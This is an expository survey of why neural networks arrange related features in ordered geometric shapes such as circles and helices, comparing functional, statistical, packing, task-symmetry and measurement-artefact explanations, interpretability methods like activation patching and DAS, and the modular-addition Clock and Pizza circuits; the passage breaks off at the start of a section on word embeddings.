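# Why neural networks arrange features in ordered multidimensional shapes: functional explanations and their rivals

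## Ordered features and the explanations proposed for them

Feature geometry is the study of where a trained neural network places related concepts in the space of its internal states. The placement often follows the concepts' natural order. In several language models, the days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order, as do the months. Numbers lie along a helix, and one model represents the length of a line of text as a position on a rippling curve. These shapes form during training without a programmer specifying them, as an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce the loss, a measure of its errors.

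Researchers disagree about why these shapes form. Some think the order exists because later parts of the network compute with the whole shape. Others attribute it to the statistics of text, the need to fit many values into few dimensions, the structure of whatever the network has to predict, or the methods used to plot the shapes. The answer matters to anyone who wants to read or edit a model's internal states. If the model computes with a shape, an edit that breaks the shape will also break the computation, but a shape that only mirrors the training text may not affect anything the model does.

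### Activations, directions and superposition

A neural network turns input into output through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on a list of numbers. The list at one layer is an activation. Its numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional activation space.

Most of the networks in this debate are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer reads this vector and adds its result to it. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still a standard test subject, the vector has 768 dimensions. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head compares a query vector at one position with key vectors at that position and earlier ones, and copies most from the positions that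 match best. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works within a single position. It projects the vector up to a larger set of units called neurons (3,072 in GPT-2 small), applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back down.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, for example that the text is in French. The usual starting assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, gives each feature its own direction and treats an activation as a weighted sum of directions:

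$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i \mathbf{v}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and text has far more properties than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent the additional features by using a much larger set of directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The small overlaps cause interference between features, but this does little damage because features are sparse (few are present at once). A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an auxiliary network trained to undo this compression. It approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and its training penalises both the reconstruction error and the number of directions used.

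### Features with more than one dimension

A circle needs two dimensions, which raises the question of whether the weekday circle is one feature or merely two ordinary features side by side. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, answered with a condition that they call irreducibility. Take the cloud of points that a feature produces across many inputs. Rotate and shift it in any way, then split the coordinates into two groups, $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$. The feature is reducible if some choice of rotation makes the two groups statistically independent,

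$$p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = p(\mathbf{a})\,p(\mathbf{b}),$$

or if it separates the cloud into two parts that never occur together, one of which has fewer dimensions. Latitude and longitude might be reducible in the first way. Dog breeds would be reducible in the second, if each breed had its own direction and only one were active at a time. A multidimensional feature is one that escapes both conditions under every rotation. A continuous, evenly filled circle escapes them: its horizontal coordinate narrows the vertical one to two possible values, and no straight line captures more than two of its points. Real clouds are noisy, so Engels and colleagues also defined graded versions. One score is the smallest mutual information (how much one coordinate tells about the other) over all rotations, and the other is the largest share of points that fits inside a thin band around a line.

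Neither score depends on the order in which a feature's values are arranged. If all weekdays were equally common, swapping Tuesday and Friday on the circle would leave both scores unchanged. The scores also don't depend on whether or how the network uses the feature, since they are computed only from the distribution of activations over inputs.

Whether a circular feature refutes the linear representation hypothesis depends on what "linear" means. In the July 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, a collection of research notes from the AI company Anthropic, Chris Olah separated two claims that he thought the word had combined, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Mathematical linearity has two parts. Features combine by addition, so the activation for two features together is the sum of their separate contributions. Scaling represents intensity,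 so stretching a feature's vector makes the same feature stronger without changing its meaning. A circular feature can satisfy both parts even though it isn't one-dimensional. Each weekday then lies on its own ray from the origin, up to a constant shift, and moving from Tuesday to Wednesday means changing the angle.

Olah considered the mathematical property much more important than the other. Most interpretability methods would need only small changes if features turned out to be multidimensional, whereas a failure of addition or scaling would reopen basic questions about how to read a network's weights. Olah also noticed that nearby points on a curved feature are almost parallel vectors, yet the model may need to tell them apart. The curve may therefore have to bend through extra dimensions that look like noise in a plot of its main directions.

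### The order as the thing to explain

In June 2024 Jake Mendel argued, in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, that the field had no concepts for the most interesting part of these findings. He assumed for the sake of argument that SAEs work perfectly. One researcher could then describe an activation space to another by listing every feature in plain words, along with the inputs that activate it. Under the superposition hypothesis, the researcher could add little about the feature directions except that they are nearly perpendicular, perhaps with a table of correlations between features. A colleague who built a copy from this description would place the weekdays roughly at random, and the copy would hold less information than the original. Sending the SAE's actual list of directions would fix the copy, but it would explain no more than sending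 the network's raw weights.

On this view, it is much more surprising that the weekdays are in order than that they resemble one another or share a subspace. Mendel also suspected that such structure is common and that the known cases were just the easiest to find, because circles lie in a plane, where they are easy to plot, and earlier work on modular arithmetic had taught people to look for them. Two-dimensional maps of SAE features, which show elaborate neighbourhoods of related meanings, also suggested that such structure is common.

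Mendel could imagine three ways of filling the gap. There might be no general account, only a separate explanation for each circle or cluster. A general theory of placement might add to superposition without changing its list of features. Or a new theory might replace superposition and explain the success of SAEs as a by-product, an outcome to which Mendel gave substantial probability. SAE training is somewhat like clustering, and a clustering algorithm can find groups in a space that is organised by some other principle. For example, if the distance between two sentences always equalled their difference in meaning, sentences about blue boats would lie near sentences about other boats and near sentences about other blue things. The algorithm would find clear groups there, but they would be a consequence of the space being organised by distance in meaning.

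Later work has weakened the premise that superposition leaves placement nearly arbitrary. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it) on lists of which of 10,000 common words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia text. The directions for the twelve month words formed a circle in calendar order. Earlier toy models of superposition had mostly used independent features, for which any overlap between directions is unwanted interference. Months are correlated with each other and with seasonal words, so an overlap between "December" and "Christmas" helps the network reconstruct "Christmas".

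In a smaller experiment showing when this happens, Prieto and colleagues gave networks twelve artificial features with cyclic correlations. With fewer than six dimensions available, a network with a nonlinear decoder arranged the features in a circle matching their correlations. With six to ten, it used pairs of opposed directions, and with twelve it gave each feature its own dimension. Weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, favours the correlated arrangement even when more dimensions are available, because projecting $d$ features onto an $m$-dimensional subspace requires weights whose squares sum to $m$, while giving every feature a direction of roughly unit length requires a sum of about $d$.

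Mendel's hypothetical description did allow for a table of correlations, so the disagreement is about how much of the geometry such a table determines. In this autoencoder, the correlations determine the order of the months. But the autoencoder only has to reproduce its input, while a language model has later layers that might use the circle.

### The functional explanation

A functional explanation says that a shape is present because later computation reads it as a unit. It combines two claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other. The weaker is the use claim, that some later component reads the shape. The origin claim adds that training produced the shape because reading it lowered the loss. If a model is asked what day comes three days after Friday, and a later layer works out the answer from an angle on the weekday circle, the use claim is true. But the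 circle might have formed earlier, from patterns in text, and the later layer might have learned to use it afterwards. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) make the converse point in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, that explaining how a geometry arose does not settle how the model uses it.

A network does not necessarily use an ordered shape as a unit. Hindupur and colleagues trained a one-layer attention model to report the largest number seen so far in a sequence of numbers from 1 to 1,000. The model placed the numbers along a curve, which the field calls a representation manifold. One straight direction accounted for 70% of the variance, and the numbers almost always increased along it. Replacing only that component of a number's vector changed which position won the comparison at 40% of the places where it could have, and changed the identity of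 the reported number at under 1%. Replacing the rest of the vector changed the identity at 92% and the comparison at under 3%. Comparing numbers and identifying the one to report therefore relied on different parts of the curve, and neither operation required the whole curve.

Evidence from the same model about the origins of this geometry is mixed. Standard attention scores a match by multiplying vectors together, which gives longer vectors higher scores. When Hindupur and colleagues replaced it with attention based on distance, the dominant order direction disappeared, so the computation had shaped that part of the geometry. The bend in the other dimensions persisted even after a change to the decoder made it unnecessary. A single manifold may therefore need more than one explanation.

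### The rival explanations

The statistical explanation is that the shape reflects patterns in the data. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, observed that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them. They proved that this symmetry produces the corresponding geometry in word embedding models, which assign one vector to each word and have no later layers to use it.

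According to the packing explanation, the shape solves a storage problem. A network that must keep many character counts apart could give each its own perpendicular direction, but this takes one dimension per count. It could instead place them all on a straight line, which takes only one dimension but crowds neighbouring counts together. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a curve that ripples through an intermediate number of dimensions as the best compromise between the two. It also describes later components computing with the curve, so it combines a packing explanation of the curve's origin with a claim about its use.

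A third rival explanation attributes the ordered shape to what the network must predict. If the correct answers to a task have a symmetry, any accurate solution must respect it. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) develops this argument for small networks. The symmetry confines the possible solutions to a lower-dimensional set, and training, which favors small weights, then selects an orderly member of that set, a closed helix. This is close to the functional explanation, but it places the cause in the task's correct answers rather than in the parts of the network that read the shape.

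The last possibility is that the method of measurement creates the shape or exaggerates it. Most pictures of feature geometry come from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a cloud of points varies most. Dyer and Kording's *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), a commentary on work by the neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn, warns that such methods optimise particular statistical properties of the data and need not agree with the most intuitive explanation. Shinn's example was the "phantom oscillation", a wave that PCA produces from data with no wave in it. Noise can cause it, and so can smoothness over time or space. According to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), the telltale sign is a series of waves, one frequency per component, with the slowest explaining the most variance. Circles need particular care because the principal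 components are sines and cosines whenever the similarity between two values depends only on their separation around a cycle, whatever caused that similarity. A ring in the first two components is therefore weak evidence for any particular cause.

Averaging the activations for each value before applying PCA, as researchers often do, adds a further risk. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) points out that the result describes the centres of the groups. Individual tokens could scatter widely around those centres or fall into several clumps. Some studies have checked their rings by other means. *Context Is King* (2026) measured rings in eight models by comparing similarities between concepts with those of an ideal ring. The scores closely tracked how clean the ring looked under PCA (rank correlation 0.93) and how well the models could name a concept's neighbours (0.83).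 The sample is small, but the link with behaviour would be hard to explain if the rings were purely an artefact.

| Explanation | Prediction that sets it apart | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | With data and width fixed, changing what later layers compute changes the shape | The same shape forms where nothing reads it |
| Statistical | Co-occurrence counts give the shape in advance, even for models with no later layers | The counts change thoroughly and the shape stays |
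| Packing | Fewer dimensions, or more values to store, bring more bending and overlap | The shape ignores the space available |
| Structure of what must be predicted | Networks of different design reach the same shape on the same task | Equally accurate networks settle on different shapes |
| Artefact | Shuffled or merely smooth data give the same picture | Moving the state along the shape changes the output in order |

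Several explanations in the table can be true at once. The month circle of Prieto and colleagues formed only when words were correlated and dimensions were scarce. The evidence listed against the functional explanation counts only against its claim about why the shapes form, because a shape that forms in one network without any component that uses it may still be used in another.

### Methods for testing use and origin

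The easiest test is probing, in which a researcher trains a simple model, usually a linear one, to predict the concept from activations. Success shows that the activations contain the information. In the running-maximum model, a linear probe recovered the number with an $R^2$ of 0.981, but the probe's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.216 with the direction that governed comparison. Ablation goes further. The researcher deletes part of an activation, for instance by setting it to its average, and checks whether the output gets worse.

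Activation patching replaces part of an activation with its value from another input. Run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component. Then run it on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place of the component's own. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component matters for recalling locations. A finer version swaps only the part that lies along a unit direction $\mathbf{v}$. With $p_A$ and $p_B$ as the projections of the two activations onto $\mathbf{v}$, the patched activation is

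$$\mathbf{act}_B + (p_A - p_B)\,\mathbf{v}.$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS) automates the choice of subspace. The researcher writes down a causal model of the task, such as "add the offset to the starting day, modulo seven". An optimiser then looks for a change of coordinates under which swapping certain coordinates between two runs gives the output that the causal model predicts. The network's weights stay frozen. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), is the share of swaps on fresh pairs of inputs after which the output matches the prediction. A high score is informative only if the coordinate change is restricted to a certain kind, normally linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be aligned with any algorithm if the coordinate change can be arbitrarily powerful.

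Steering changes activations while a model runs to push its output in a chosen way. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that moving smoothly between the centres of weekday clusters, such as that of "Wednesday", steers a model along the manifold. This supports the claim that the model uses the manifold, but researchers also need to test a straight path between the same two days before attributing the effect to the curve. Reading weights requires no intervention, because the matrices of a head or an MLP layer show directly which directions in the residual stream it responds to.

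All of these methods examine a finished network, but the origin claim is about training. Testing it requires changing either the computation used in training, as with distance-based attention, or the data. Such changes have to be thorough: when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months occur together, the circle persisted at moderate embedding sizes. They attribute this to an underlying variable, plausibly the time of year, that also governs how months occur with other words, so deleting those sentences removed only part of the pattern.

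### Features of the activations and features of the model

Order in activations is weak evidence that a network uses that order, even when the methods used to find it are sound. Activations are transformations of the data, so they inherit its structure, including structure that no computation in the network depends on. Suppose a network receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, that always fall on some intricate curve in the training data, but treats them as unrelated. Anyone who plots the activations will find the curve. It is a real and reproducible feature of the activations, but it plays no part in how the network works. Calendar order in text could reach a language model's activations in the same way.

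A network can also use directions that PCA and SAEs miss. If an MLP layer uses ten neurons to compute $x^2$ from $x$, only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space matters, the one that the output weights read. The distribution of activations doesn't distinguish this direction from others, so PCA or an SAE will probably return different ones. An SAE can also divide a space into different features from those that later layers read. Given red and blue squares and circles, it tends to learn four features such as "blue square", even if later layers read colour and shape separately, because one active feature per object is sparser than two.

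Mendel similarly argued in a footnote that a dataset contains far more structure than any current model uses, and that a powerful enough tool, such as a very nonlinear probe, will find structure that the model cannot use. The remedy is to include information about the model's computation in the search, drawn from its weights, gradients or later-layer activations.

### Patches that succeed by the wrong route

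Patching may not answer this objection, because its effect on the output can travel along a path that the undisturbed model never uses, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input. Given $x$, it sets the units to $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but dormant, because it always holds zero. Only the third carries the input to the output.

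Suppose we now patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units. Because the runs differ in the disconnected unit, the patch also changes the dormant one, and the hidden state becomes $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if we had patched the third unit. Someone who saw only the output would conclude that this direction encodes the number.

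Makelov and colleagues studied a realistic case in GPT-2 small, where the task was to finish sentences that introduce two people, say Mary and John, then name John again as the giver of an object and break off just before the recipient. The right next word is Mary, the name that appears only once. Earlier analysis had shown that heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the position of the repeated name, that heads in layers 9 to 11 read it, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Replacing that MLP's entire activation did not weaken the model's preference for the right name. Yet DAS found a single direction in the MLP's activation space that removed 46.7% of the preference when patched. At least three quarters of the dimensions in that space have no effect on the MLP's output, because the projection back to the residual stream cancels them. When Makelov and colleagues removed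 those dimensions from the direction, its effect fell to 13.5%. A direction that DAS found in the residual stream passed the corresponding check, going from 140.7% to 127.5%, where figures above 100% mean that the preference reverses on average.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to calling any of this an illusion. They applied the stripping test to the third unit of the toy network, which does carry the signal, and it failed too, with the stripped patch giving 1.8 where the full patch gives 5. They argued that directions that matter will usually overlap with directions that the next step ignores, and that this is an ordinary fact about distributed representations. They also pointed out that the GPT-2 patch flipped only 4.2% of the model's answers, which they would read as a failure to find any structure.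 The reply shows that the test cannot define an illusory direction. It does not explain why patching one direction had a large effect in a layer when replacing the whole layer had no such effect, and that comparison is easy to run.

A related problem especially affects ordered shapes, because patching only some of the coordinates of a point on a curved shape tends to move it off the shape. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use a disc as an example. Combining the horizontal coordinate of one point on its edge with the vertical coordinate of another can give a point 1.41 times the radius from the centre, where no natural activation lies. A patch on a weekday circle therefore has to move both coordinates together. Grant and colleagues found that patched states drift from the natural distribution under several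 common methods, including DAS. Some of this drift is harmless because it doesn't affect what later layers compute, but some can activate hidden pathways.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested how often real results depend on hidden pathways, which had been a matter of opinion. Liu and Chen planted such pathways in four language models, where they stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt. DAS readily found them when trained on the altered models. In a task about gendered pronouns, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on planted pathways, provided that these pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. In unaltered versions of GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on abnormal neuron activity. The figure reached about 30% on a grammar task in unaltered Qwen2.5-7B, the largest model tested, but this was for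 a version of DAS that Liu and Chen had deliberately barred from the subspace carrying the genuine signal. Their detector is unreliable when every neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is abnormal, so the low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia do not rule out hidden pathways of that kind.

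## Modular addition in small trained networks

The functional explanation is easiest to check in a network that does only one task and is small enough to analyze in detail. Many of the networks researchers have analyzed this way do modular addition, where the answer is the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by some number $p$, written $a+b \bmod p$. Hours on a clock add this way, with $p=12$.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 113. The network received two numbers and an equals sign, and chose among 113 possible answers. Each number was a separate token with its own learned vector, so nothing in the input indicated that 8 comes after 7. They trained on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested on the rest. The network quickly memorised the training pairs but failed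 on the others until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

### How the network adds angles

After training, the number vectors lay on several circles at once. Nanda and colleagues found the circles with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable size in the embedding matrix, the table of number vectors. Frequency $k$ places the number $a$ at the point $(\cos(w_k a), \sin(w_k a))$ on a circle, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Adding 1 to $a$ moves the point by $k/113$ of a full turn.

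The attention and MLP layers then combine the coordinates of the two inputs according to the school identities for the sum of two angles. With $\theta$ for the first number's angle, $w_k a$, and $\phi$ for the second's, $w_k b$, these are

$$\cos(\theta+\phi) = \cos\theta\cos\phi - \sin\theta\sin\phi$$

for the new horizontal coordinate and

$$\sin(\theta+\phi) = \sin\theta\cos\phi + \cos\theta\sin\phi$$

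for the new vertical one.

Finally, the output weights give each candidate answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ equals $a+b \bmod p$. A readout from a single circle would be fragile. Adjacent positions on a circle of 113 are only 3.2 degrees apart, so the right answer would score 1 and the answers next to it 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from several frequencies. Answers that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on another, and only the right answer scores 1 on all of them.

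The weights fit this description closely. The matrix that turns MLP activity into answer scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. The remainder has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. The sine or cosine of $w_k(a+b)$ explains more than 90% of the variance in MLP activity along each direction.

Ablations confirmed that the network depends on these directions. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the ten directions of MLP activity, the test loss fell by half, from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $1.19 \times 10^{-7}$. When they removed the ten and kept everything else, it rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that comes from guessing evenly among 113 answers. They also deleted every wave from the final scores except those at the five key frequencies, and the loss dropped by 70%. However, the embeddings contained a sixth frequency that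 had no substantial role in later layers, so even in this network, where the evidence for use is especially strong, one of the circles was barely used.

### Adding on a clock face and on a line

On a 12-position clock, each position is 30 degrees, so 9 and 5 correspond to 270 and 150 degrees. These add up to 420 degrees. A full turn is 360, so this is the same direction as 60 degrees, or position 2. Adding the angles gives the right answer without a separate step to check whether 9 + 5 is more than 12.

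Applying the identities to the coordinates gives the same result. The number 9 sits at $(0, -1)$ and 5 at $(-0.87, 0.5)$. The new cosine is $0 \times (-0.87) - (-1) \times 0.5 = 0.5$, and the new sine is $(-1) \times (-0.87) + 0 \times 0.5 = 0.87$. The point $(0.5, 0.87)$ lies at 60 degrees. In the readout, position 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and position 8, on the opposite side, scores $-1$.

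If the numbers 0 to 11 sit at equal steps along a straight line, a linear operation on two of them can't compute their sum modulo 12. It can only produce something of the form $\alpha a + \beta b + \gamma$. The pairs $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ have the same answer, so $\alpha$ must equal $\beta$. The pairs $(0,0)$ and $(11,1)$ also have the same answer, so $12\alpha = 0$. Both weights must then be zero, and the operation returns the same value for every pair. A linear readout of the ordinary sum can't handle the wrap-around either. If each answer's score is a straight-line function of that sum, the sums for which an answer scores highest form one unbroken stretch. The answer 2 could not score highest at both 2 and 14 without also scoring highest at every sum in between.

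A network with nonlinear neurons could still use a line, by detecting sums of 12 or more and subtracting 12. The circle has the advantage that adding a fixed number is a rotation, which is linear and needs no special case at the end of the range. When both numbers vary, the circle also needs a nonlinear step, because the identities multiply the coordinates of $a$ by those of $b$.

### Clock and Pizza

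Networks can supply that nonlinear step in more than one way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed to weight all positions equally, which left it unable to multiply one input by the other. Both kinds usually arranged the number vectors in circles, but the researchers concluded that they computed with the circles differently.

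"The Clock and the Pizza" gives the name Clock to the method that Nanda and colleagues had described, which multiplies coordinates and moves around the rim. The other method, Pizza, works inside the circle by averaging the two input vectors to get their midpoint. For 9 and 5 on the 12-hour clock, the midpoint lies at 210 degrees, halfway between 150 and 270, and at half the radius from the centre. For 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, it lies on the rim at 30 degrees. The midpoints of all pairs with this answer lie on the same straight line through the centre. The network only has to identify which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, contains the midpoint. This requires an absolute value, which the simple nonlinear units of an MLP layer can easily compute.

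The two methods fail in different places. In Pizza, numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their midpoint at the centre, where all the slices meet. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both end up there, although their sums are 8 and 10. The score for answer $c$ accordingly has an extra factor that shrinks as the inputs move apart:

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

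Zhong and colleagues tested this by reducing the embeddings to one circle at a time. In the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula then explained 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. That network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on the others. The ordinary network got every sum right with three circles. The earlier ablations had acted on the MLP layer and the output. Reducing the embeddings showed that the embedding circles were enough to support the computation.

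Later work disputes the contrast between the two methods but supports the broader point that a shape does not show how the network uses it. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined the combined inputs to all neurons that share a frequency, including in models published by Zhong and colleagues. In both the supposed Clock and the supposed Pizza, these inputs formed the same filled disc, the shape produced by adding pairs of points on a circle. They concluded that the Clock, though possible in theory, "does not occur naturally in practice." But a third design, which passes the two number vectors to the MLP side by side instead of adding them, produced a torus, the doughnut-shaped surface that keeps both angles separate. Circular embeddings can therefore lead to different intermediate shapes, which a plot of the embeddings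 alone would not reveal.

Zhong and colleagues also found that networks can solve the task without forming a clean circle. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers that reached 100% validation accuracy met their criterion for circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. Some of the networks that failed it had embeddings that resembled lines or looping three-dimensional curves. The criterion required the first four principal components to be almost perfect waves, so a network could fail it and still use some circular structure.

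### Why training favours circles

A network could in principle answer correctly with number vectors in no particular order, so the circle's success doesn't explain why training finds it. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation based on the margin, which is the gap between the scores of the right answer and the best wrong one, measured on the input where that gap is smallest. Larger weights can inflate any gap, so the paper compares margins with the total size of the weights held fixed.

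The theorem assumes a network trained on the complete addition table, with one hidden layer of at least $4(p-1)$ neurons that each add their inputs and square the result. It also assumes an unusual measure of weight size, the $L_{2,3}$ norm, which adds up the cubes of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. Under these conditions, in every network with the largest possible margin, each active neuron's weights are cosine waves of a single frequency, and the network uses every frequency at least once. Neurons that share a frequency but whose waves start at different points place the numbers around a circle.

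The central step of the proof is short. A neuron's average contribution to the margin is proportional to

$$\sum_{j \neq 0} \hat{u}(j)\,\hat{v}(j)\,\hat{w}(-j),$$

where $\hat{u}$, $\hat{v}$ and $\hat{w}$ are the strengths at frequency $j$ of its weights from the first number, from the second number and to the answers. The limit on weight size fixes the sum of the squares of these strengths. Suppose a neuron with a single frequency contributes 1. Dividing the same budget equally between two frequencies multiplies each strength by 0.71 and each product of three strengths by 0.35, so the two products together contribute only 0.71. Concentrating on one frequency is the better use of the weights. Morwani and colleagues also constructed a network that solves the whole table without sparse frequencies, and its margin is lower.

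This is a fully functional account, because the waves are optimal due to the squaring and linear readout that follow. But it describes the best possible network, not how training reaches it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses training. It proves for a simplified network that frequencies compete within each neuron, and that the one that comes to dominate is the one that starts out strongest and best aligned between input and output weights. The theorem of Morwani and colleagues also predicts that all frequencies appear, whereas the transformer of Nanda and colleagues used only five of 56. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) attributes this difference to architecture. It reports that networks with learned embeddings or more than one hidden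 layer use far fewer frequencies, a number that grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and proves that so few are enough for a reasonable margin.

In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, Hyeonbin Hwang and Yeachan Park start from the symmetries of the task instead of the network's weights. For modular addition, the relevant symmetries are commutativity ($x+y = y+x$) and associativity ($(x+y)+z = x+(y+z)$). Hwang and Park measured how far a network's predictions violated these rules, over 20 training runs per task. Runs reliably reached perfect test accuracy once the violation fell below a certain level. Penalising violations made networks generalise up to about a hundred times sooner in a setting without weight decay. The embeddings usually became visibly circular only after the networks generalised, as weight decay reduced the number of dimensions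 the embeddings occupied.

Hwang and Park's mathematical result is weaker evidence than these experiments. It assumes that the numbers lie within a continuous, closed, one-dimensional space that has its own commutative and associative addition, and concludes that this space must be a circle, possibly wound through many dimensions as a closed helix. The assumption nearly settles the conclusion, since a circle is the only connected space of this kind. Commutativity and associativity alone would not imply a circle. XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit in binary, has both properties, but under XOR every number combined with itself gives zero, and on a circle this is true only of a half turn or no turn. The result therefore explains why a one-dimensional solution would be circular, but not why the network learns a one-dimensional solution, which Hwang and Park attribute to training's tendency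 to produce small weights.

The role of weight decay is unsettled. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without some form of regularisation (a penalty or constraint that discourages complicated solutions). However, Hwang and Park's two-layer network, trained on 80% of the pairs without weight decay, reached perfect test accuracy.

### When the task and the data share a symmetry

It is difficult to show that the task explains these circles, because the training data are the addition table. Any cyclic symmetry in the rule is also present in the examples, so a statistical explanation might predict the same circles.

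Simple co-occurrence counts do not predict the circles these networks learn. In the full addition table, each first number appears once with every second number and once with every answer. Knowing that $a=7$ therefore gives no information about $b$ alone or $c$ alone, and 7 co-occurs with 8 as often as with 60. A random sample of the table makes these counts slightly uneven but gives them no cyclic pattern. Pairwise counts of month names in ordinary text, by contrast, already reflect the order of the calendar.

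Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* that counts of triples do contain the pattern. For a fixed $a$, listing the answer for each $b$ gives the original sequence of numbers shifted by $a$ places. All such shifts have the same eigenvectors (patterns that a shift changes only by a constant factor), which are the Fourier waves. Wang and colleagues derived the main terms that drive the weights early in training, when the weights are still small. They found that the triple counts appear in these terms and make each frequency grow separately. In a small test with $p=7$, about half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations predicted it correctly for 93% of those neurons. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation covers only part of training.

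This statistical account also depends on how the neurons respond to input, because the triple counts enter the equations only through the curvature of that response at zero. Networks with squaring neurons generalised well. Networks with tanh neurons, whose response has no curvature at zero, generalised poorly, and linear networks could hardly learn the training pairs. The triples were the same in each case, so the statistics alone do not determine what a network learns.

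Changing the operation changes the geometry, but this doesn't show which of the two explanations is right, because it also changes the data. For XOR on the numbers 0 to 63, Wang and colleagues predicted and then observed weights that follow Hadamard patterns, each of which divides the numbers into two equal halves, instead of waves around a circle. For modular multiplication, *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the network does use circles, but with the numbers in a different order. Modulo 7, for instance, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. When the numbers are placed around a circle in that order, multiplying them amounts to adding their angles. The order therefore depends on the operation, and counting order is the special case that suits addition.

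Modular addition establishes part of the origin claim. The tokens began without any order and pairwise counts could not supply one, so the circles formed only because the network had to produce the right sums. A shortage of space did not force the circles either, since the vectors of Nanda and colleagues had 128 dimensions, enough to give each of the 113 numbers its own perpendicular direction. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) similarly contrasts the flat circle in these networks with the prediction of neural collapse, a theory of classifiers, that classes spread evenly in $p-1$ dimensions. It also notes that the output weights typically become orderly before the embeddings do. This timing would be expected if the output weights shaped the embeddings, but it is only suggestive because both sets of weights learn from the same answers.

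Here, the claim about lowering the loss holds only if "loss" includes the penalty on weight size. The network had already memorised the training pairs when the circuit formed, between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, and its errors on them had almost vanished. The circles produced the same answers with smaller weights.

The experiments cannot establish that networks form the circle because it helps them add, rather than because the examples are symmetric, since the triples in the data also define the computation to be learned. The closest thing to a separate test comes from Zhong and colleagues, who added layers while keeping the addition table unchanged and saw the share of circular networks fall from 34% to between 6% and 12%. That suggests that the later computation influences the shape, but extra layers change many other things too. Even if a circle forms for the sake of addition in a small network,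 similar circles in language models need not serve the same purpose. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B represents months on a circle but answers questions about them using ordinary base-10 addition.

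## Word embeddings, where no later layer reads the shape

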